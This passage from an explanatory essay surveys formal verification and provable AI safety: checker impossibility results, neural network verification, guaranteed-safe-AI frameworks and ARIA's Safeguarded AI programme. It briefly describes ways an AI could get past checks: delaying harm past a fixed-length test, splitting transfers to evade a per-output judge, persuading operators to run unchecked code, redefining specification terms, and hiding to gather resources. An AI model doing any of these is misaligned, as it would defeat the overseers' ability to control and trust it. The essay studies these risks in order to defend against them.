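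Any checker that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe ones. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does something unsafe only if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and act unsafely, so the checker would have approved an unsafe program. Since the checker never does that, no such certificate exists, and the program searches forever without doing anything unsafe. People can follow this argument, see that the program is safe, and add it to the checker's approved list. But the same construction would then produce another safe program that the improved checker could not approve.

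### What a time limit changes

In practice, a computer can cut a program off after an hour. A checker then only has to find out whether the program opens the safe within that hour, which it can do by running the program for an hour in a sandbox, where it can't affect anything outside.

Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the program. An adversary can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the program has an hour to run and the checker takes ten minutes to predict that it won't open the safe, the program has 50 minutes left to open it. A checker that is never wrong must therefore take about an hour on this program, allowing for the extra time that one program needs to simulate another.

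He tried this with eight checkers and eight time limits. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. Each of the other seven was wrong at every limit about the program written to defeat it. These included one that simulated half the run, one that looked for the forbidden instruction in the code and one that flipped a coin.

Limited memory also makes checking possible in principle. A computer has finitely many possible states, and if it returns to an earlier one without any new input, it will repeat itself for ever. But a machine with 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 letters, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

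Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an impossibility result holds even for finite hardware. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no general method can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. The theorem limits what one method can do across infinitely many cases, but a single machine of known size has only finitely many states to check.

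### 2.2 million random programs

The programs in these proofs are designed to defeat a checker. To find out how often ordinary programs would also defeat one, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of the 2.2 million programs were unsafe, and at every length at least half of the unsafe ones opened the safe within six steps. The table shows how a simple test, which runs a program for a fixed number of steps, performed on the longest programs.

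| Steps in the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | None |

Longer tests did not solve the problem with the two secret reports. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs at some lengths. In the longest tests, each wrongly rejected program published the same endless report whatever the secret, but at a speed that depended on it, so one copy was always ahead when the test stopped.

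Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is rare unless someone is trying to defeat the checker. The evidence is good for this kind of random program, though his error rates exclude programs whose true status he could not establish, and these may include some of the hardest cases. An AI that wanted to get a harmful program past the checker would not choose one at random. It could beat a 128-step test by writing a program that waits for 128 steps and then opens the safe.

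### An approved list

A checker can still be useful without judging every program correctly. Pérez-Acle divides programs into those a checker must admit, those it must refuse, and safe programs that it may admit or refuse. The checker needs only an approved list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. If the only programs a bank needs to run are payroll programs written from one safe template, the checker can admit programs that match the template and reject the rest.

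Some existing systems work in a similar way. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the author supplies a proof with each program and the computer checks the proof.

Checking programs against a simple list of forbidden instructions may exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a certain basic type and approved only those with no forbidden instruction anywhere. This admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated list could admit more safe programs, but no list can admit all of them and still reject every unsafe one.

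### Results that depend on their definitions

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, strictly defined "safe", "trusted" and "generally intelligent" and proved that no AI can be all three at the same time. The Friendly AI programme would be hopeless if this result held for the ordinary senses of these words.

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
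- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Suppose an AI called *A* judges whether programs always finish, and a program runs *A* on the program's own code. If *A* answers that the program finishes, the program loops for ever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A safe *A* can't answer that the program finishes, because doing so would make the answer false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts *A* can prove this. A person has solved a problem that *A* cannot, which means that *A* is not an AGI.

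People can fail the same kind of test. Alice cannot truthfully answer yes to the question "Will Alice give an answer other than yes?" Bob can answer it correctly if he trusts Alice never to say anything false, but this doesn't make him more intelligent than she is. A second AI that trusted *A* could also solve *A*'s problem. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, a system that cannot answer one specially constructed question is not an AGI, however capable it is at everything else.

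Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of safety also differs greatly from the ordinary one. Under their definition, an AI that emptied people's bank accounts would be safe if all its claims were true, and a harmless AI would be unsafe if it got one sum wrong. They acknowledge that an AI could have all three properties under looser definitions. They also prove a similar limit for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of certain answers, so the result doesn't depend entirely on demanding perfection.

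Hasan (2026) reaches a broader conclusion in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, but the proof doesn't support it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million sevens, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves.

Hasan considers a record of what an AI did and a policy the AI was supposed to follow. The theorem is that every sound proof system has a level of complexity above which it can never prove both that a particular record complies with the policy and that the record is that complex. Suppose a system could prove both things about some record with a complexity above a million bits. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the record. If the program were 10,000 bits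 long, the record's complexity would be at most 10,000 bits, which contradicts the proof.

From this, Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. But a verifier can prove that a record complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 30 and the record contains a million unpredictable speeds from a car's log. A computer can check each speed against the limit, even though it is often impossible to prove that such a record is complex, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974.

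### Programs designed for checking

The usual reply to the halting problem, which sceptics also make about the Löbian obstacle, is that engineers can write programs that are easy to verify and refuse to run anything else. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this reply in a footnote to their 2013 paper on tiling. Omohundro has since given the same answer to critics who doubt that people can prove AI systems safe.

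The reply is right about what the theorems rule out. A self-improving AI that uses only rewrites it can prove safe will miss some safe ones, but this matters only if the ones it misses are much better than the ones it can prove safe. An AI that has to supply proofs also has a reason to write simple programs. For example, it can use a loop that counts down from a fixed number, which plainly finishes.

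*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from parts with proven properties and making sure that the whole system always stops. Most neural networks already stop after each calculation, because they apply a fixed number of operations to an input of fixed size. In principle, someone could test such a network on every possible input, but this is impractical even for small inputs. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

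Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the network produces it. A second program, the judge, approves the output or replaces it with a default that the judge already accepts. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, though the designers still need a judge that captures what people want.

The guarantee can fail once the network runs in a loop, as when a language model acts as an agent and keeps taking steps until it finishes a task. The agent might never stop, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. If a bank's judge blocks transfers above $10,000, an agent can still make ten transfers of $9,000. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps, which makes it possible in principle to check the whole run. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the AI safe, and the check might still take far too long.

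### Networks that nobody designed to be checked

This reply is harder to apply to the AI systems people actually build. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well, whether or not they make a proof easy. The network's calculations always finish, so the halting problem isn't the main obstacle. But the reply works for the network itself only if training can produce networks that are easy to verify, or if verification tools can handle the networks that training already produces.

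Local robustness is the property researchers have studied most. A network that correctly identifies a photograph of a cat is locally robust around that photograph if no sufficiently small change to the pixels alters its answer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how verifiers try to prove this by calculating upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs.

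The simplest method calculates the range of each quantity separately, which can make the bounds too wide. Suppose that *x* and *y* each lie between −1 and 1. Then *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* each lie between −2 and 2. The sum of these two expressions is 2*x*, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a verifier that does not track how they are related will conclude only that it lies between −4 and 4. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, relying partly on this method shifted a bound by about 6 for a network with four layers and by nearly 800 for one with six.

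Better methods keep track of these relationships. If the bounds are still too wide, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone, so the verifier can treat each possibility separately. But 50 such units can produce up to 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) combinations. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports an unfinished project with a similar result for simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning.

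According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), current verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion parameters in a single layer, but they were measuring memory use, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful. They also obtained a complete proof for a much more realistic network, an image classifier with 100 categories.

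Researchers have begun to verify other properties and kinds of network. *NNV3* (2026) describes tools that can certify networks for power grids and video, and can check whether a network still works after small changes to its parameters, such as those caused by faulty hardware. These demonstrations show only that the methods can work, and the computation required grows with the size of the grid, the number of video frames or the number of layers affected.

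Verifiers don't always agree. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the rules of earlier competitions tolerated small numerical errors, so one tool could prove a property while another found an acceptable counterexample to it. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but many verification methods still assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe neural network verification as an open problem.

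Even a verifier that could handle the largest language models would need a suitable property to prove. Local robustness concerns small changes to one input, but a Friendly AI would have to behave well on every input it might receive, including requests nobody had thought of.

Omohundro's approach partly avoids this difficulty by leaving the AI unverified and checking only the proofs it supplies with its programs and designs. This is probably the best use of the design-for-verification reply, because the AI can then be any sort of network. But the checker covers only what people submit to it, so the proofs for other programs won't help if the AI can persuade an operator to run one unchecked.

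## Proving things about AI in the physical world

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful computer chips should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed safety requirements.

Friendly AI needed a proof about the AI's own goal. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the proofs would be about the programs, designs and actions the AI produced, so the AI could have any goal. They argued that people could use the work of an AI they didn't trust, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem.

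### Locks on every machine

One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They wanted a safeguard at every stage. The design software would release only molecules that were provably safe for people, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would start without a proof of safety. Each safeguard, which they call a provable contract, would check an action against a formal specification before the machine could carry it out. They would apply these contracts first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

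Some of these specifications are easy to write, such as "nobody can log in to this computer without valid credentials". Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. They use this to argue for better security in critical infrastructure, but it also shows a limit of proof. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code would have been correct, but it would have offered little reassurance because the code was so easy to guess.

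### World model, specification and verifier

In May 2024 Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, turned the idea into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They called for developers of dangerous AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. They compared AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

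They did not think testing alone could achieve this for AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Even a good test record can go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

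The framework has three parts.

- The world model takes something the AI might do and describes what could happen as a result. Where nobody knows the probabilities, it can give a range of possibilities instead.
- The safety specification takes those possible results and determines which are acceptable.
- The verifier takes the AI system, the world model and the specification, and produces a guarantee that people can check. This may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it fails.

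A safety specification must be something the system can satisfy completely, unlike a goal such as "make the waiting list as short as possible". Dalrymple and colleagues wanted this so that the AI would have no reason to keep looking for more extreme plans. It helps only if the specification is right. If the rule is that nobody on the hospital's list has waited more than a year, the AI could satisfy it completely by deleting the list.

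Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how rigorous it is. Level 0 means the part is left out. The table gives some of the higher levels.

| Part | Level 1 | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
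| Specification | People judge safety by intuition | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Level 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Level 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran for ever | Level 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Engineers can mix levels within one system, using a strict model for its sensors and a looser one for the people around it. But Dalrymple and colleagues consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches Level 8, where it can calculate how much of the system it has left unchecked. At Level 9, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure. For the specification, Level 7 is a full list of human values, which Yudkowsky decided in 2004 not to write.

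### A controller for a power grid

Electricity grids are a natural place to try this. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project on using AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain. Each device would learn to make its own decisions while working with the others. Grid operators have not adopted this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees, so the team is writing safety specifications and building test problems and a software platform.

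A much simpler invented example shows what a guarantee might look like. A grid should run at 50 hertz, and its frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply. A small neural network reads the frequency once a second and sets how much power a large battery adds or absorbs.

The specification is that the frequency always stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The world model is a single equation. If *x* is how far the frequency is from 50 hertz, then one second later it will be

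*x* + *b*(*x*) + *d*,

where *b*(*x*) is the effect of the battery and *d* is the effect of everything else, such as kettles and passing clouds. Past records suggest that *d* is never more than 0.1 hertz in either direction, so the engineers put that limit into the model.

Because the verifier can't test every frequency for every future second, it searches for a certificate, which here is a narrower range, 49.8 to 50.2 hertz, with three properties.

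1. The grid starts inside the range.
2. The whole range meets the specification.
3. From any frequency in the range, and for any disturbance the model allows, the grid will still be in the range one second later.

The third property takes the most work to prove. The verifier calculates bounds on the network's output, which show that the battery always removes at least half of the deviation without overshooting. At the edge of the range, where the deviation is 0.2 hertz, the battery leaves at most 0.1 hertz and the disturbance adds at most 0.1 hertz, so the deviation is still no more than 0.2 hertz.

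The frequency will therefore always meet the specification. Staying in the range is an invariant, the same kind of property Yudkowsky wanted for an AI's goal, but far easier to state.

Real grids need much more complicated certificates. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests training AI to find them, including certificates that are themselves neural networks. A certificate may be very hard to find, but it is much easier to check.

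Suppose the frequency is 49.9 hertz when a storm knocks out a power station and a major cable in the same second. Losing both pushes the frequency down by 0.5 hertz. The battery halves the existing deviation to 0.05 hertz, but the frequency still drops to 49.45 hertz and breaks the specification. The theorem remains true, because it covered only disturbances of up to 0.1 hertz.

The engineers could put larger disturbances into the model, but only up to 0.25 hertz, because with a battery that halves the deviation, the certified range extends twice as far from 50 hertz as the largest disturbance. Certifying the grid against the storm would require paying for a stronger battery.

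They could also add a monitor that checks the model's assumptions while the grid is running and switches to a backup controller if one fails. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for self-driving cars. It would help with problems that build up slowly, but in this storm the frequency leaves the permitted range before the monitor's next reading.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for an unreliable model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof will meet its specification for *n* steps with a probability of at least

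(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds. If ε, the bound on the chance of failure in each second, is one in a billion, the guaranteed probability of a year without failure is about 97%. If ε is one in ten million, that probability is only about 4%, though the grid may do much better. Yudkowsky wanted proof to stop risk accumulating in this way over many rewrites, but when a system acts in the world, every second is another chance for something to happen that is missing from the model.

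The specification can also omit something people need. If the battery consists of thousands of parked cars, the controller could keep the grid frequency perfect by draining them, leaving their owners without enough charge to drive in the morning.

### Rules for biology and society

The grid is an easy case because engineers built it and know the equations. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that most of the dangers people fear from AI are harder cases. We have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules for biology, let alone society, so nobody can write the world model that a proof would need. Even with complete rules, predicting what a drug will do to a patient would require data about the state of that patient's body, and the available data are poor.

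Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, made up of the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Engineers' formal models of fluids, materials and circuits rest on this theory, and researchers have begun writing such models in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

In an earlier passage that *On Controllability of AI* quotes, Goertzel worried that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance the next time physicists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate under some conditions, and that a specification can forbid the AI from taking the system outside those conditions.

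But this doesn't answer Dickson, because nobody can calculate what a virus does to a person by starting from particles. One reader of the exchange pointed out that someone who knew only particle physics could not predict the different kinds of ice that form under pressure. People learned about them from experiments. Biology's working rules also come from experiments, so they have gaps wherever nobody has done the right ones.

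Dalrymple and colleagues accept the point about starting conditions. They write that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They propose estimating those facts from data and allowing generously for error.

A model of the physical world doesn't have to predict what a person will do if it lists everything the person might do and the verifier checks every possibility. This method is sound but can be very restrictive. If the model of a street allows any pedestrian to leap in front of a car at any moment, the verifier may certify the car as safe only at walking pace. If the model rules such leaps out, the proof doesn't guarantee the safety of a pedestrian who makes one.

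There is also a more ambitious argument that if AI can be as dangerous as people fear, accurate enough world models must be possible. The AI systems people fear most are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate picture of the world. But this doesn't show that the picture would be complete enough for a proof of safety, because an AI could cause harm by knowing about a single weakness, while a guarantee has to account for all of them.

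Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and with a world model they are at least written down. This is an advantage because people can look for mistakes in a published list of assumptions, as they have with seL4. But "guaranteed safe" then means "safe if the model is right", and Dickson objected that nobody can make the model right for biology and society.

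Another reader's example shows how quickly the model can grow. Proving that attackers can't break into a program mostly requires facts about that program. But a proof that the program will never harm another computer would need to cover every machine it could contact, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered fault in somebody's old database server. The reader thought that proving a piece of DNA harmless would be a much harder version of the same problem.

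### A thousand years of microbiology

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he liked formal verification but thought many papers claimed too much for it.

He considered even small language models, with a few billion parameters, far too large to verify. He added that proofs that treat a network's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real network. Supporters of provable safety largely agree that neural networks are too large to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro expected most powerful deployed systems to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, the verifier can check the AI's output instead of the network itself.

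Hatfield-Dodds's next objection to that framework is that introducing a world model only moves the problem, since somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The two kinds of work overlap more than this suggests. To put the right limit in their equation, the grid engineers would first have had to ask what could go wrong in a storm, and the verifier would then have shown that the battery was too weak.

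He was most scathing about the proposal for DNA synthesis machines, which he said would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a proof of safety would also need quantum chemistry calculations that nobody can do.

The 2024 framework suggests a much more modest lock, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That seems feasible, since the machine could compare each order with a list. But the lock seemed necessary because of Tegmark and Omohundro's story, in which an AI designs the virus, and a list of known pathogens might not include it.

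Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that software written for verification would match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He welcomed verified software where it could compete, but expected other kinds of AI to do the rest, which people would still have to make safe. He thought restricting AI to writing tools would not hold for long, because somebody would soon ask a tool for the best next action and run it in a loop.

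Tegmark and Omohundro answered that researchers could study what a network had learned and use AI to rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. If this worked for the most capable networks, verified systems might lose little or nothing in performance. Doing this would require a far better understanding of networks than anyone had in 2023. Ammann's plan for smaller systems, such as a grid controller, avoids the rewriting by finding certificates for the network itself.

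### Losing the race

Friendly AI faced a similar objection long before these proposals. Suppose a careful team needs ten years to build a superintelligence and another five to prove it safe. A careless team that starts three years later and also needs ten years to build one will finish two years before the careful team, so even a perfect proof would come too late to protect anyone.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that everybody should have to meet the same requirement. They compare this to drug regulation. Every company has to convince officials that a drug is safe before selling it, so none of them gains by skipping the trials. For AI, the chips themselves would enforce the rule.

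This would remove the careless team's advantage if every chip factory took part before anybody built the dangerous system. It would also make the proof depend on the sort of political agreement that Hibbard wanted in 2003 and MIRI wants now. Omohundro has acknowledged that the most dangerous period would be before such an arrangement was in place, when an AI might try to hide and gather resources. One reader worried that a hostile AI could build its own machines in a hidden place, without the locks.

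### What ARIA set out to show

A British programme tried to win this political argument by example. At the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government, Dalrymple (2023) proposed that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without being harmed by it. Dickson doubted that people would eventually be able to build auditable models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on, but ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* includes this among the agency's founding beliefs.

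The programme, Safeguarded AI, had £59 million. According to Ammann, its first aim was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. She and Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what the AI does against a specification. One group of researchers would develop the mathematical languages and software, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

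ARIA changed this plan several times. In November 2025 it cancelled the £18 million competition to train specialised AI. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's explanation that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won. The money went to the software tools instead.

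ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, which it says has falsified a hypothesis the programme relied on, that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. According to her revised plan of May 2026, a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to help society withstand attacks.

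The race objection was therefore at least partly right. ARIA wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI to the public than a general-purpose chat service, but AI advanced before ARIA could finish. This doesn't show that the method fails on a grid, because ARIA cancelled the second round for strategic reasons before anyone could find out.

In August 2026 ARIA moved its whole Mathematics for Safe AI research area into another called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA said that the original beliefs still held and that no active funding was affected, so this change mattered much less than the earlier ones.

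Much of the work so far has been on foundations. In August 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 theory projects, seven of them closed. Together they are meant to produce a roughly dissertation-length document that defines languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The first application projects are continuing to their planned end. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, built mathematical models of the processes they described and is now testing tools with companies. Eight newer projects aim to prove software secure, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

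### When AI writes the proofs

The progress that upset ARIA's plan has also made proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard library called MetaMath in 2020, and that a Meta system proved 82.6% two years later. Ammann cites a 2025 paper in *Nature* on AI that reasons formally at the level of a mathematical olympiad, and a 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program on its own, a job that would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. With AI producing code at that speed, people can't check it all by hand. Dalrymple also expects cheating to be much harder for AI when it must prove that its code works in every case than when the code only has to pass tests.

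There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack on real machines. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems with verified components, including the seL4 kernel, held up against sustained attempts to break into them. One was a helicopter with people on board. But these proofs took experts a great deal of work, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the program. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, asks whether AI can now help verify industrial software at a useful speed. It announces £20 million for teams to find out, working in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their ambitions as AI improves.

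How much time faster proofs save depends on how much of the job is proof. Suppose a team needs ten days to agree on what a firewall should do and 90 days to prove that it does it. If AI makes the proof 100 times faster, the whole job takes about 11 days instead of 100. For an AI that advises on epidemics, the team might need 90 days for the specification and world model and ten for the proof. The same speedup would then save less than ten days.

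These figures are invented, but they help explain why cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. ARIA's stated reasons are that the need is urgent and that researchers get results faster with software than with physical systems. People can also write down exactly what a program does, and often what they want it to do.

AI can help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking it to criticise a draft, or to find cases where two drafts disagree. For the grid of parked cars, it could show the operators a cold night on which one draft leaves drivers stranded and the other allows a short power cut. The operators would then understand the difference, but they would still have to decide which draft to use.

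Letting the AI make the choice would again give it a chance to cheat. If it has to prove that a firewall blocks every unauthorised message, and it also gets to define "unauthorised", it can produce a short, correct proof by defining the word so that no message qualifies. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully. Her programme is looking for ways to show people a specification's hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It also funds work on how those affected could agree on acceptable risks, a question Yudkowsky faced when he tried to combine everyone's wishes.

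World models improve even more slowly when they depend on observation. An AI could write a thousand models of storm damage overnight, but it may take years of observing storms to find out which one is right.

### From a proof to a safety case

Because a proof covers only part of what can go wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Above some level of risk or capability, the burden would be on the developer to show that the AI was safe. Society could set the standard by deciding how many accidents of each size it would accept in a year.

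The certificate would be one piece of evidence in the safety case for the grid. The operator would also need records to justify the limit of 0.1 hertz, tests of the battery, and a plan for storms that exceed the limit. A regulator would want to know that the program running in the control room was the one the proof covered. Ammann calls this an unsolved problem whenever a proof passes from one organisation to another, especially if the company wants to keep its program secret.

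A safety case for a general-purpose chatbot is much harder to imagine, because people use chatbots for almost everything. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it and what they do next, so the world model would have to be enormous. The designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as difficult for systems whose workings people can't inspect.
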